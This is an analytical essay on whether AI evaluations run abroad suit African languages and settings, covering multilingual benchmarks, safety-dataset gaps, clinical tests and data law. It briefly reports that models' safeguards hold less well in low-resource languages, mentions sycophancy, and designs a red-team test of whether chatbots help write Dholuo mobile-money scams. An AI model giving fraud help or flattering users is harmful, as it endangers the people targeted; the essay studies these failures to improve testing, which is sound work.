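An experiment could show how far African governments can rely on foreign tests. A small African team would choose about thirty AI tools that foreign institutes had evaluated. Using only the reports, the team would predict how each tool would perform in a particular clinic, bank or school, and then test it there. If the predictions were nearly always right and the surprises were minor, most local tests would be a poor use of scarce specialists. If the team found several dangerous failures with no sign of them in the reports, the results would support Ireri and colleagues, or Orembo if the failures came from how people used the tools.

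Governments could measure the benefits lost to delay at the same time by introducing a tool in some clinics a few months before others, in random order. The case for moving quickly would be stronger if the first clinics saw large benefits and few serious errors, all of which staff could correct. Governments would also have more reason to rely on foreign institutes if they shared full reports in confidence, as happened with lenacapavir, and let African testers take part in the testing.

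## Whether tests made elsewhere miss failures in African languages and settings

Africa has about 2,000 languages, and developers test their models in very few of them, so governments have no foreign test results to rely on for the rest. Researchers have spent several years comparing how models perform in English and in larger African languages such as Swahili and Hausa, but they have measured accuracy much more often than safety.

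### How many languages models support

In October 2026, Capital FM reported that major AI models supported only 42 African languages, and that just four of these (Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy) received consistent coverage. The figures come from *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 20 models. The count is a poor guide to today's chatbots because the developers of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and most of the other large models in the review did not clearly document which languages their models support. The 42 languages therefore come mainly from older, smaller models and from models built for African languages. The older model mT5 covers 14 African languages, and the translation model NLLB-200 covers 38.

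The total also depends on which models researchers include. *Toucan* (2024) lists Cheetah, a model that covers 517 African languages. Counts differ even for the same model, since *Toucan* gives 23 African languages for NLLB instead of 38.

A model may also "support" a language without working well in it. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, prompted GPT-4o in many languages and checked whether it replied in the same one. It did so reliably in Swahili, but in Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara it often failed or switched to English. The main cause is probably a shortage of training text. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large training collection of non-English web text.

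Azime and colleagues also sorted African languages by how ready they are for safety benchmarks. They judged 15 languages fully ready, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, and 10 mostly ready. They classed another 33 as "emerging", and nearly all the others lack even the standard translation test used for comparison. One of their criteria was whether people speak the language in a country with a national AI policy, which has little bearing on whether anyone could write a good test in that language.

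Work on smaller languages is only beginning. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) proposes testing GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and other models in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages spoken in Namibia. The planners know of only one other translation system made specifically for these languages.

### What the main benchmarks found

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) uses professional translations of parts of three English tests into as many as 17 African languages. One test measures whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. The second consists of school mathematics problems, and the third of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography and international law. GPT-4o did best of the 16 general-purpose models, averaging 59% in the African languages, up to 28 points below its result in English.

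The team also tested the models on questions that software had translated into English. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, improved from 37% to 48%, so some of its earlier errors apparently came from difficulty with the language rather than the subject. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 58% to 49%, presumably because the software introduced errors into questions the model had handled correctly before. A clinic that uses software to translate questions for a chatbot therefore needs a test of the two together.

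*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages, and the team has since added newer models. Most of the languages are thinly covered, with 60% appearing in fewer than five of the datasets. The team reports each model's score from the best-performing prompt, usually out of five. This is fair to the models, but the scores are probably higher than a nurse would get by asking a question once.

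AfroBench includes the science questions from Uhura, the Masakhane benchmark in six African languages. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 80% of the questions correctly in English, 62% in Swahili, 27% in Yoruba and 6% in Amharic. Guessing would give about 25%. GPT-4o averaged 86% when Ojo and colleagues tested it on the questions. OpenAI, which had developed the questions with outside researchers, also found that GPT-4o narrowed the gap to English.

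### Whether the gap to English has narrowed

The table shows results from a shorter version of AfroBench, with seven tasks in 14 African languages. In each pair, the older model's scores come from Ojo and colleagues and the newer model's from Azime and colleagues. All six models are now outdated, but their scores show how the gap has changed and how easily a change can mislead.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap in points |
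|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |

The gap shrank by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, but the African average rose by only one. The rest came from a lower English score, though the newer model is unlikely to be worse at English. Nearly all of the fall comes from two tasks, reading comprehension and general knowledge, on which other models also had strange results. Llama 4, for example, got only 11% of the English general knowledge questions right, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. A score that far below chance usually means the scoring software did not recognise the model's answers.

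The gap still narrows without those two tasks, from 19.0 points for GPT-4o to 15.5 for GPT-4.1, but by less than in the table. Almost all of the change comes from better results in African languages. Gemma's improvement is much clearer, because its average for African languages rose by nine points while its English score hardly changed.

More recent models seem much closer to parity in the larger African languages. *Multilingual Q&A*, a leaderboard from the AI company Interfaze, gives the company's own model 89.8% in Swahili and 83.9% in Yoruba on a translated general knowledge test, compared with 91.9% in French. AnotherWrapper's *GMMLU* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an average of 94% across 42 languages on a similar test. Such an average can hide a serious weakness, because a model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 60% in the last would still average 94%.

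Multiple-choice tests also show how well a model reads a language, but not how well it writes it. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) compares translations of scientific texts between English and six African languages. From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3.1, the score for translating Yoruba into English rose from 46.0 to 55.7, while the score for translating English into Yoruba rose only from 18.9 to 20.0. The reference translations or the scoring method may partly explain why the English-to-Yoruba score is low and barely rose. But if the difference is real, a chatbot could understand a patient's question in Yoruba and still answer it badly.

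Models have improved quickly at writing Kinyarwanda. RWS, a language services company, found in late 2024 that no model could write coherent text in the language. In its later study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.56 out of 5. By then, a ministry that rejected chatbots because of the earlier result would have been relying on outdated evidence.

Despite these gains, a March 2026 report in *The Economist* found that top models still underperform in languages other than English. Chair (2026) discusses the report in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, written for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and is especially worried about healthcare, where patients who use other languages might get less reliable guidance than English speakers.

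### Costs and speech

Accuracy tests do not measure the cost of running a model, which can be much higher in African languages. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text needs about 1.5 times as many tokens for Swahili as for the same text in English, and more than 7 times as many for Amharic. The extra tokens also slow the response and reduce how much text fits into the model's working memory. A hospital in Addis Ababa could therefore choose a model for its test scores and then be unable to afford to run it. The size of the gap depends on how the system splits text, and the one in Google's Gemma 4 needs only about 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English.

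Most tests also leave out speech. Earlier benchmarks for African languages mostly used text, while *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of questions about African cultures, includes images and audio. MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* explains that many speakers of African languages learned to read and write in English or French, if at all. A chatbot that reads Hausa perfectly is of little use to them if it cannot understand spoken Hausa.

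### What a translated test measures

IrokoBench and Uhura are both translations of English tests, which lets researchers compare languages on the same questions. However, a bad translation can look like a weakness in the model.

Suppose a model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly in any language, but the translation of a tenth of the questions is so bad that it can only guess the answers. Its expected score on the translated test is 83.5%. Researchers would report a gap of 6.5 points, although the model is equally good in both languages. That gap is nearly as large as the one between French and Yoruba on Interfaze's leaderboard.

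Azime and colleagues attribute some of the low translation scores for Yoruba to known faults in FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences. Several popular benchmarks are built on these sentences, so the same faults can appear in results that look independent.

Translations are hardest to check in the languages where errors are most likely. Adelani and colleagues had language coordinators correct the translations in IrokoBench and then used software to estimate their quality. The estimates were low for Lingala, Twi and Wolof, but the team concluded that they were unreliable because the software had not learned those languages. In earlier work on Twi, the software's estimates had agreed only weakly with human judgement. Translations into small languages therefore depend on a few human reviewers, and outside testers have few ways to check their work.

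Translated tests can also miss failures. For the multiple-choice part of IrokoBench, Adelani and colleagues chose subjects that they considered international or free of cultural bias. This makes comparisons between languages fairer, but the test cannot show whether a model knows how land inheritance works in Ghana or which documents a Kenyan clinic requires. A model trained on the public English originals could also recognise a translated question and recall the answer without being able to reason well in the language.

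Many people in Nairobi mix Swahili and English, and a test in textbook Swahili may not show how a model handles that mixture. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that developers design safety filters in English and check them on benchmarks that barely resemble everyday conversation in the Global South.

### Safety tests and the data behind them

Safeguards have generally held less well in low-resource languages than in English, although developers have narrowed the gap in newer models. Researchers have also studied these languages less. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field concentrated on English and that the imbalance was growing.

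In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), Peppin and colleagues argue that where models have gaps in language ability, they also have gaps in safety. When little text is available in a language, models learn it poorly and safety teams have little data for training or testing them. Automated judges are also less reliable in these languages, and developers have no standard way to disclose which languages they support. *Position: Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) adds that companies often extend a model to new languages first and add safety work later, with translated data, fewer human raters and less red teaming.

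In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 public datasets. For six kinds of harm, they checked whether the datasets contained text that people had originally written in French, Swahili and Hausa, their examples of languages with much, some and little data.

| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original |
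| Harassment | Original | Original | Original |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted from other languages | Original |
| Extremism | None | Original, but only partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted from other languages | Original |
| Misinformation | Artificial or translated | Original | Translated |

The lack of Hausa data on self-harm is the most worrying result. People often speak about suicide indirectly, and an English test translated into flawless Hausa would not contain the hints that a Hausa speaker might use. The test may therefore not show whether a model recognises someone in danger.

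One project produced worse data in Hausa than in Swahili, although its researchers used the same software and checks for both. They translated safety policies and sample conversations from English and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policies scored 93 and the Hausa policies 66, but the researchers released both. The Hausa conversations also scored 93, so the software could translate conversations into Hausa well, but not formal policies. A single native speaker had checked 20 samples in each language.

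Some datasets are also smaller than described. The makers of one Hausa test described 986 items but had released only 300. Another Hausa dataset is supposed to include more than 17,000 posts, but the folder listed for them does not exist. Onuoha and colleagues still include that dataset in their totals, so even less Hausa data is usable than their count suggests. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so a model that passes two of these tests has not necessarily passed two independent tests.

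Azime and colleagues nevertheless list Hausa among the languages fully ready for safety testing. The two papers are compatible because Azime and colleagues mostly measured general text, translation quality and the number of speakers. Hausa has enough of these to build a good safety test, but much of that test still has to be written.

Missing public data does not prove that a model will fail, because developers may have private data and a model can apply a rule it learned in English to other languages. French also has gaps. The audit found no original French data on misinformation, while Swahili has some because researchers studied a Kenyan election. The audit is still a good reason to test models on self-harm in Hausa.

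### When a language gap is a safety gap

A model that writes poor Wolof might give a patient dangerous instructions, but it would also write unconvincing phishing messages. A higher accuracy score in Wolof can therefore mean less risk to patients but more risk to bank customers targeted by phishing.

Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests can confuse poor language ability with safety. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) notes that models' output is so unstable in some languages that safety tests often measure basic grammatical failure. If a model answers a harmful request with nonsense, a judge who looks only for harmful help will count the answer as safe. The same model may become less safe when its developer improves its grammar. Testers can avoid this mistake by recording separately whether the model understood the request, whether it refused, and whether its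 answer would have helped someone do harm.

A result for one kind of harm is also weak evidence about others. The joint exercise tested models on fraud in Kiswahili, but fraud is not among the six harms in the audit by Onuoha and colleagues. Someone who read that public institutes had tested models in Kiswahili could wrongly assume that the tests included conversations about suicide.

### Medical tests and African clinics

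In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, bases its scoring rules on doctors' opinions. The Kenyan critics warn that such rules can reflect regional habits or individual doctors' preferences. For example, a doctor in a rich country might award points for ordering a scan when the guideline for a rural clinic says to treat the patient at once. A model that followed the local guideline would then lose points for good advice.

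Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each scoring rule to a specific version of a clinical guideline and to a rating of the evidence behind it, which would make the rules easier to check and update. But this would not always settle which guideline to use. *Beyond the Benchmark*, from Qhala, the Kenyan company behind the critique, mentions a study that found more than 90 guidelines in use among frontline health workers in Kenya. The critics identified a way HealthBench could mislead a Kenyan hospital, but they ran no models and so did not measure how often it does.

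*Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open medical models on more than 100 herbal remedies collected from ten African countries. The results are hard to interpret because each question offered two herbal remedies and two Western medicines, and the correct answer was always a herbal remedy.

With no information about the patient, most of the models chose herbal and Western treatments about equally often. When the question described a patient and a country, the models nearly always chose a herbal remedy, but often the wrong one. BioMistral-7B picked the right remedy 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 48.7%, no better than chance. The question explicitly asked for a traditional herbal plant, so the switch to herbal remedies is not surprising. The models' errors in choosing between plants are more useful evidence, because a patient could take the wrong one.

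In a simpler comparison, three of the models generally preferred the Western medicine to an equally effective herbal one. Nimo and colleagues treat this preference as a cultural bias and warn that such advice may have limited practical value where traditional medicine is central. Many doctors would see the same preference as caution. The study did not measure whether either kind of advice would harm anyone, and its results may not apply to frontier models. One set of its results also has identical figures for two models in all four columns, which looks like a copying error.

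*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* is closer to what a Kenyan health ministry would want to know. It compares five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases from a local collection of 5,107. The comparison with clinicians is useful because a model that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if the staff who would otherwise decide make more. But written cases do not cover what happens when patients forget to mention a symptom or nurses misread the advice. The Kenyan studies cited by the UN's scientific panel, which found better outcomes with AI support in English, provide more evidence about such problems, but they do not show whether a foreign benchmark would have predicted the results.

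### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out whether foreign tests miss important failures, researchers would have to run a foreign test and a local one on the same version of a model. They would also need to know whether the local test's results change a decision.

Suppose a health ministry in northern Nigeria is thinking of buying a chatbot for nurses. A foreign institute writes 500 test cases in its usual way, and Nigerian clinicians write another 500 based on patients they see. Translators produce English and Hausa versions of both sets. The ministry decides in advance to buy the chatbot only if no more than 2% of its answers are dangerous. The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers.

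| Dangerous answers out of 500 | In English | In Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Cases written abroad | 4 (0.8%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Cases written in Nigeria | 9 (1.8%) | 19 (3.8%) |

Here the ministry would buy the chatbot based on the foreign test, even in translation, but reject it after the local one, which would be strong evidence for local testing. If the foreign cases had produced 19 dangerous answers in Hausa, a foreign institute with good translators would have been enough. If the Nigerian cases had produced only 9 in Hausa, the local test would not have changed the decision, although it might still have helped the developer correct mistakes.

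A model that gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases would usually produce between 4 and 16 dangerous answers in a test of 500, depending on chance. The 19 in the table would be a fairly clear warning, but the 8 and the 9 would not prove that the chatbot was safe enough. The ministry would need more test cases if the result was close to its limit.

Translation and computing would be fairly cheap. Adelani and colleagues paid $356 in Nigeria and $550 in South Africa to have 1,020 test items translated, and Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 to run each closed model on all of AfroBench. Most of the money would probably go to the clinicians who write the cases and grade 2,000 answers.

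Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this. The joint exercise included both translated tasks and tasks written in Kenya, but no purchase or release depended on the outcome. The Kenyan clinical cases would be the easiest place to start. Researchers could run the same five models on HealthBench, ask a hospital to choose one based on those scores, then show it the results on the Kenyan cases and see whether it changes its choice.

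## What law can do to create local test data

Ireri and colleagues want African governments to pass laws that support local datasets. Most of the African debate about such laws is about text and speech for training models. Testing requires different data, so a law that helps developers train a model in Hausa may do little to help people test one.

### How test data differ from training data

A useful test may have only a few hundred items, far fewer than it takes to teach a model a language. Masakhane trained its early translation models on about 100,000 sentence pairs per language, according to the Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Masakhane*. A Kenyan project described in *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) spent a year producing 30,000 sentences in each of three languages.

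However, each test item takes more work than a training example. A model learns from overall patterns, so some errors in its training data do little harm, but an error in a test directly changes the score. Any fluent speaker can record a sentence for training, but a clinician has to judge whether advice about a feverish child is dangerous.

Training data usually become more useful as more people download them, but a test loses its value once developers have trained on it. Some testers therefore keep their items secret, which also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

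### A fraud test in Dholuo

Suppose a team in western Kenya wants to know whether chatbots will help criminals write mobile-money scams in Dholuo, one of the country's larger languages.

The team uses local radio and market associations to ask people to forward scam messages they have received. After removing duplicates and messages that aren't in Dholuo, it has 250 real scams. These show which tricks criminals use, such as posing as a relative in hospital or claiming to have sent money by mistake.

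Before contributors forward a scam message, the team tells them in Dholuo what it will do with the message, who will see it and how to withdraw it. Contributors can agree to the use of their own details, but not those of a cousin whose name and number appear in the message. The team therefore replaces all names, numbers and places with invented ones.

The team then writes 500 requests that a fraudster might make to a chatbot, based on these tricks. Two Dholuo speakers separately record what kind of fraud each request involves and which answers would count as harmful help. A bank's fraud investigator settles their disagreements. If each speaker spends ten minutes on each request, the work takes about 167 hours in total. The team also writes some harmless requests, such as a bank's warning to its customers, to check that a model doesn't simply refuse to discuss money.

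Finally, the team publishes 100 of the 500 requests under a licence so that others can check its methods, and keeps the other 400 private. Developers who want a score give the team access to their model and never receive the private requests as a file.

This protects the test only partly, because testing a closed model sends every request to the company's servers. The team can ask the company to promise not to keep the requests or train on them, and can replace some each year. It can also compare how often a model fails on the published and hidden requests. If the model fails far less often on the published ones, it may have learned them. With 100 requests in one group and 400 in the other, chance can produce a gap of about 11 percentage points, so only a larger gap would be suspicious.

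### How many items a test needs

If a model fails on a share *p* of *n* test items, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the team repeated the test many times with new items, about 95 results in 100 would fall within this distance of the true rate. The margin is widest when the model fails on half the items.

| Test items | Margin at a 50% failure rate | Highest plausible failure rate if the model never fails |
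|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 points | 3% |
| 400 | about 5 points | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | about 3 points | 0.3% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. For the Dholuo test, 400 hidden items would be enough to distinguish a model that helps with half the scams from one that helps with a third. Splitting them equally among four kinds of fraud would leave 100 items for each, too few to compare the kinds closely. By the same formula, the 39% refusal rate on 64 malicious requests in the Kiswahili exercise has a margin of about 12 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 51%.

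The last column matters more for dangerous errors. A clinical model that makes none in 100 test cases may still make them in 3% of all cases, which would be far too many for most hospitals.

The formula assumes that the items are independent and representative of what people will ask. If the team wrote 400 variations on 20 scams, the test could be little more informative than one with 20 items. A small margin of error also doesn't help if the labels are wrong. A country with a limited budget would usually do better to pay for 400 carefully labelled items than for 1,000 carelessly labelled ones.

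### What existing law covers

No African country appears to have enacted a law specifically on data for evaluating AI. The laws that matter for the Dholuo team deal with public records, privacy and copyright, and legislators mostly wrote them for other purposes.

The African Union's Data Policy Framework, which its Executive Council endorsed in 2022, encourages but does not oblige governments to open public data and to let data move between African countries under common safeguards. The sixth objective of the Union's later AI strategy is to make high-quality, diverse datasets available, but like the framework, the strategy leaves legislation to member states.

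### Public records

Governments hold data that volunteers cannot collect, such as hospital records and police reports of fraud. Kenya's Access to Information Act of 2016 lets citizens ask public bodies for records. The OECD lists a national open data policy in Egypt and a framework for sharing public-sector data in Mauritius. iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reports that Kenya is also drafting a data governance policy that would create a national council and place data officers across government.

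These measures mostly concern records that officials already have. A police file may record that someone lost money to fraud without quoting the fraudulent message, and no one is required to translate or label the file for testers. The most useful records are also often the most private.

Researchers can't always use publicly owned material freely. In *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, Okorie examines the risk of copyright claims when researchers use data held by public broadcasters in South Africa and Nigeria. Years of radio in African languages could be a rich source of test items, but a broadcaster may not own every programme in its archive.

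Access laws could make testing harder. If a public institute kept a hidden test, a developer's local partner might request a copy under the law. The institute might be able to refuse under an existing exception, but a clear exemption for test items would prevent a dispute.

### Personal data in research

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is in force and has an exemption that lets an organisation reuse personal data for research, if it uses the data only for that purpose and does not publish them in a form that identifies anyone. A university could probably rely on this exemption to build a test from old clinic records. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an agency that tests a model before licensing it, or a bank that tests one before buying it, because that testing may not count as research.

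Removing names may not be enough to hide who someone is. A message about a particular debt in a particular village can identify a person to everyone who lives there, and a recording contains the speaker's voice. A hidden test carries less of this risk than a published one because fewer people see it. Privacy law and good test design are therefore both reasons to keep tests hidden.

Other countries have less law to rely on. Namibia had not finished its Data Protection Bill when it opened a national centre for datasets in September 2026. Researchers there can ask for consent, but no statute specifies when they may reuse records without it.

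### Copyright and website terms

Using scam messages in tests carries little copyright risk, because the fraudsters who wrote them are unlikely to sue. Copyright matters more for tests that use newspapers, textbooks or broadcasts. Many countries outside Africa have a copyright exception for text and data mining, which means using software to copy and analyse large amounts of material.

Masakhane's experience shows what can happen without a legal exception for text and data mining. Its early translation data came mostly from JW300, a publicly downloadable collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' religious texts. In 2023 CIPIT, an intellectual property research centre in Nairobi, found that the Witnesses' website prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane's organisers asked for permission, but the Witnesses refused, and the project had to abandon the collection. The Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance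 says this stopped ongoing translation projects and kept the community from sharing models it had already trained.

Kenyan law permits fair dealing with copyrighted works for scientific research, but CIPIT's *Right to Research and Copyright Law in Kenya Text and Data Mining* (2023) found it unclear whether this covers text and data mining. The Copyright and Related Rights Bill, 2026, would add an exception for it. However, EIFL's *Kenya and Zambia consult on copyright* (2026) points out that the bill drops a clause from the 2025 draft that would have stopped contracts from overriding copyright exceptions. EIFL, which represents libraries, wants the clause restored.

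The 2026 draft does not protect its mining exception from contracts, so a website's terms could possibly still ban mining that copyright law allowed. The JW300 ban was in terms of this kind. In the European Union, research organisations can mine works for scientific research whatever a contract says. Like the 2026 draft, Zambia's 2025 bill, on which consultation closed in March 2026, adds an exception for mining without protecting it from contracts.

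According to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From Kenya’s New Intellectual Property Bill*, a separate Intellectual Property Bill now before the National Assembly would repeal the Copyright Act and fold it into a single statute. This further complicates Kenya's bill, because it is uncertain how Parliament will fit the two together.

South Africa has been trying to reform its copyright law for even longer. Parliament first passed the Copyright Amendment Bill in 2019, the president sent it back in 2020, and Parliament passed a revised version in 2024. In June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld the bill's "fair use" clause, which allows some copying without permission, but struck down several exceptions for education (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Post Judgment Media Summary*, 2026). The president cannot sign the bill until Parliament corrects it.

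The law firm Adams & Adams, which acted for one of the outside parties in the case, argues in *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026) that the judgment prevents companies from relying on fair use to copy works in bulk and train systems that compete with the originals. The firm also notes that neither the current Act nor the bill has an exception for text and data mining.

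Even if the firm is right about training, testers would have a better case for fair use, because a hidden test containing 400 short extracts does not give the public a substitute for the newspapers they came from. But the fair use clause is not yet law, and a court would still have to agree. A short exception for testing would give researchers more certainty, and publishers would have much less reason to oppose it than an exception for training.

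### Sending test items abroad

In July 2026 Kenya published a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies. It proposes keeping "sensitive and strategic" public datasets in the country, on government-controlled cloud services. The policy was still unfinished in December. Kenya is meanwhile finalising an arrangement with the European Union to make it easier to send personal data in both directions.

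Such rules could help keep a hidden test private, but they could also make it unusable. A Kenyan hospital that tests a closed American model with real patient cases sends those cases abroad. If the law treated them as sensitive public data, the hospital might be able to test only models it can run on its own computers. A joint test with a foreign institute would have the same problem.

Testers can reduce the difficulty by writing realistic cases about invented patients. They could also ask a developer to run the model on secure hardware that both sides trust, so that the developer cannot read the test questions and the testers cannot copy the model. Lawmakers would help most by saying in advance when testers may send test questions abroad and what the developer must promise to do with them.

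Kenya's AI Bill will not settle this question soon. iAfrica reports that a Senate committee recommended in October 2026 that the Senate wait until the national policy was ready before proceeding with the bill. The bill was due for a second reading on 26 November, but no outcome had appeared by 1 December. The High Court has given the government and Parliament until 13 May 2027 to complete a legal and policy framework for AI.

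### Public money for language data

A government can also pay for the data. South Africa's National Centre for Human Language Technology funded the collection of 50 to 60 hours of transcribed speech in each of 11 languages. Researchers had published a description of this work by 2014. Nigeria is developing Atlas, a model for its three largest languages and Nigerian-accented English. The OECD reports that the country emphasizes collecting good data and developing models for health, agriculture, law and public administration.

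Both programmes aim mainly to build technology, but their data could also be useful to testers if the organisers set some aside before anyone trains a model on it. This is easy at the start but almost impossible later, because no one can be certain of removing the data's influence from a trained model. A funder could therefore require every new language project to reserve, say, 1,000 items for testing and have experts label them.

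### Open release and community licences

The makers of a dataset have to decide who may use it and on what terms. Many African projects use Creative Commons licences. CC BY lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the source, while CC0 doesn't require credit. For example, volunteers who recorded their voices for the Kenyan corpora in Mozilla's Common Voice released their recordings under CC0.

Open release lets anyone check the data, combine them with other data and build on them without asking permission. A small team in Malawi can use them without hiring a lawyer, and the data remain available if the original project runs out of money. *Swivuriso* (2025) released its collection of South African speech under CC BY so that it would be open, but also describes the shortcomings of standard licences for community data.

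Critics reply that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power. Speakers of a language may give their recordings away and then pay a foreign company for products built with them. Creative Commons' *CC licenses data governance and the African context* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation's licences cannot prevent this, and that funders often require CC BY or CC0, which leaves communities little choice.

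Lawyers and researchers have written two African alternatives. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) argues for the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which requires users to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in countries the World Bank classes as high-income must also first provide a benefit that the dataset's owner chooses, such as money, training or access to computers.

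The Esethu licence, which the South African company Lelapa AI helped to develop, allows free use of data for research and lets African companies use the data commercially, but charges companies from elsewhere. A local partner must spend the fees on more data in the same language (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025, *The Esethu Framework*). The table compares the terms for some possible users.

| User | CC BY | NOODL | Esethu |
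|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Lagos | Credit | Credit and sharing of adaptations | Free |
| AI company in China | Credit | Credit and sharing of adaptations | Fee |
| AI company in the United States | Credit | An agreed benefit as well | Fee |
| British public institute doing research | Credit | An agreed benefit as well | Free |

NOODL's treatment of China is an obvious weakness, as Tarkowski (2026) points out in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*. Some of the world's largest AI companies are Chinese, but China is not in the high-income group. The rule also puts a British safety institute in the same category as an American AI company, which seems unhelpful if the aim is to encourage testing.

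Some advocates of openness object that NOODL restricts data that should be available to everyone. Tarkowski rejects this because the licence still lets everybody use the data on standard terms, and most of the world can do so without paying. A stronger, practical objection is that users in rich countries have to contact the owner and agree on a benefit before starting work, and some will choose another dataset. Supporters see that contact as an advantage because it forces companies to deal with the people who made the data.

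### Whether the new licences have worked

There is hardly any evidence of the effects of licences like NOODL. NOODL was first used for recordings of Dholuo, a language that about 5 million people speak. Contributors took part in workshops on how to share the recordings and chose the licence themselves. Their choice shows that an informed community can prefer such terms, but it does not show that anyone has yet benefited from them.

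The NOODL licence applies to *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, as well as to the dataset that Tarkowski describes as its only use. Its use in *Mafoko* is not an independent endorsement, because Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria worked on both the licence and the collection. The Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned Tarkowski's review, also has an interest in the licence because Mozilla's data projects supported its development. Tarkowski nevertheless discusses the licence's problems openly, including the question of what a community could do if a company ignored the terms.

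Esethu's economic case depends on a projection by Rajab and colleagues that reinvesting licence fees could turn 10 hours of isiXhosa speech into 893 hours within a year. They assume that monthly fees start at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and grow by 20% each quarter.

The stated assumptions don't seem to lead to that result. Twelve months of such fees would total about 16% of the original cost, which would pay for less than two more hours of speech at the original cost per hour. The projection would hold only with far more revenue or far cheaper recordings, and the paper reports no actual income from licences.

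The lack of a suitable licence can also keep data from being released. Rajab and colleagues mention a Namibian project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations, but could not release them because no African licence would benefit the people who had made them. A dataset that some foreign companies have to pay for is clearly better than an unreleased one.

Other groups decide case by case. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) describes datasets in Ghanaian languages whose owners consider each commercial request separately. This is flexible but takes time from a mostly volunteer team.

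Nobody outside the testing team needs a copy of a hidden test. The team can offer a developer a score in exchange for something the team needs, such as several years of access to the model. That access could serve as the benefit NOODL requires, and most testers would value it more than a small fee. Once a test is published, no licence can make it secret again, even if a court later punishes whoever misused it.

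### Gitau's proposal for clinical AI

The most detailed proposal for a law on test data is in *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (Gitau, 2025), an undergraduate law dissertation written at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Cecil Abungu supervised it and later co-wrote the paper with Gitau and Ireri, so the dissertation is an early version of an idea that the February 2026 recommendation only mentions.

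Gitau is concerned about medical models that contain too little information about African languages, traditional medicines, genetic diversity and tropical diseases. The proposed law would require government to collect anonymised health data that represent local patients and share them with developers for testing. A separate arm of government would check the developers' results, license systems for a limited period and fine companies that broke the rules. If officials withheld the data without a good reason, a developer could take them to court.

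Private testing firms would do much of the routine work. Governments would encourage them with grants, tax relief and cheap loans, and would accredit and supervise them. Developers would have to test their systems on local data, report the results and carry liability insurance. These duties would apply both to companies that make general models and to those that adapt them for hospitals, so that neither could avoid them by blaming the other.

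A legal duty on government to provide test data goes well beyond what most African governments are considering, but it would make the same data available to local companies and foreign developers. A small company in Kigali cannot collect records from dozens of hospitals, and a foreign developer may see no commercial reason to do so.

A weakness of Gitau's plan is that developers can train on any records the government gives them, so good results on those records will no longer show much about how well their systems work. Gitau wants to keep testing methods secret, citing Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests, but does not apply the same caution to the data. The government could fix this by giving developers one set of records and keeping another for its own checks.

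Complete secrecy would prevent outside experts from finding faulty questions. A panel of clinicians from several countries could inspect the hidden cases under a confidentiality agreement. Gitau would allow publication of overall scores, which would help patients a little, but hospitals would also need to know what kinds of mistakes a model makes.

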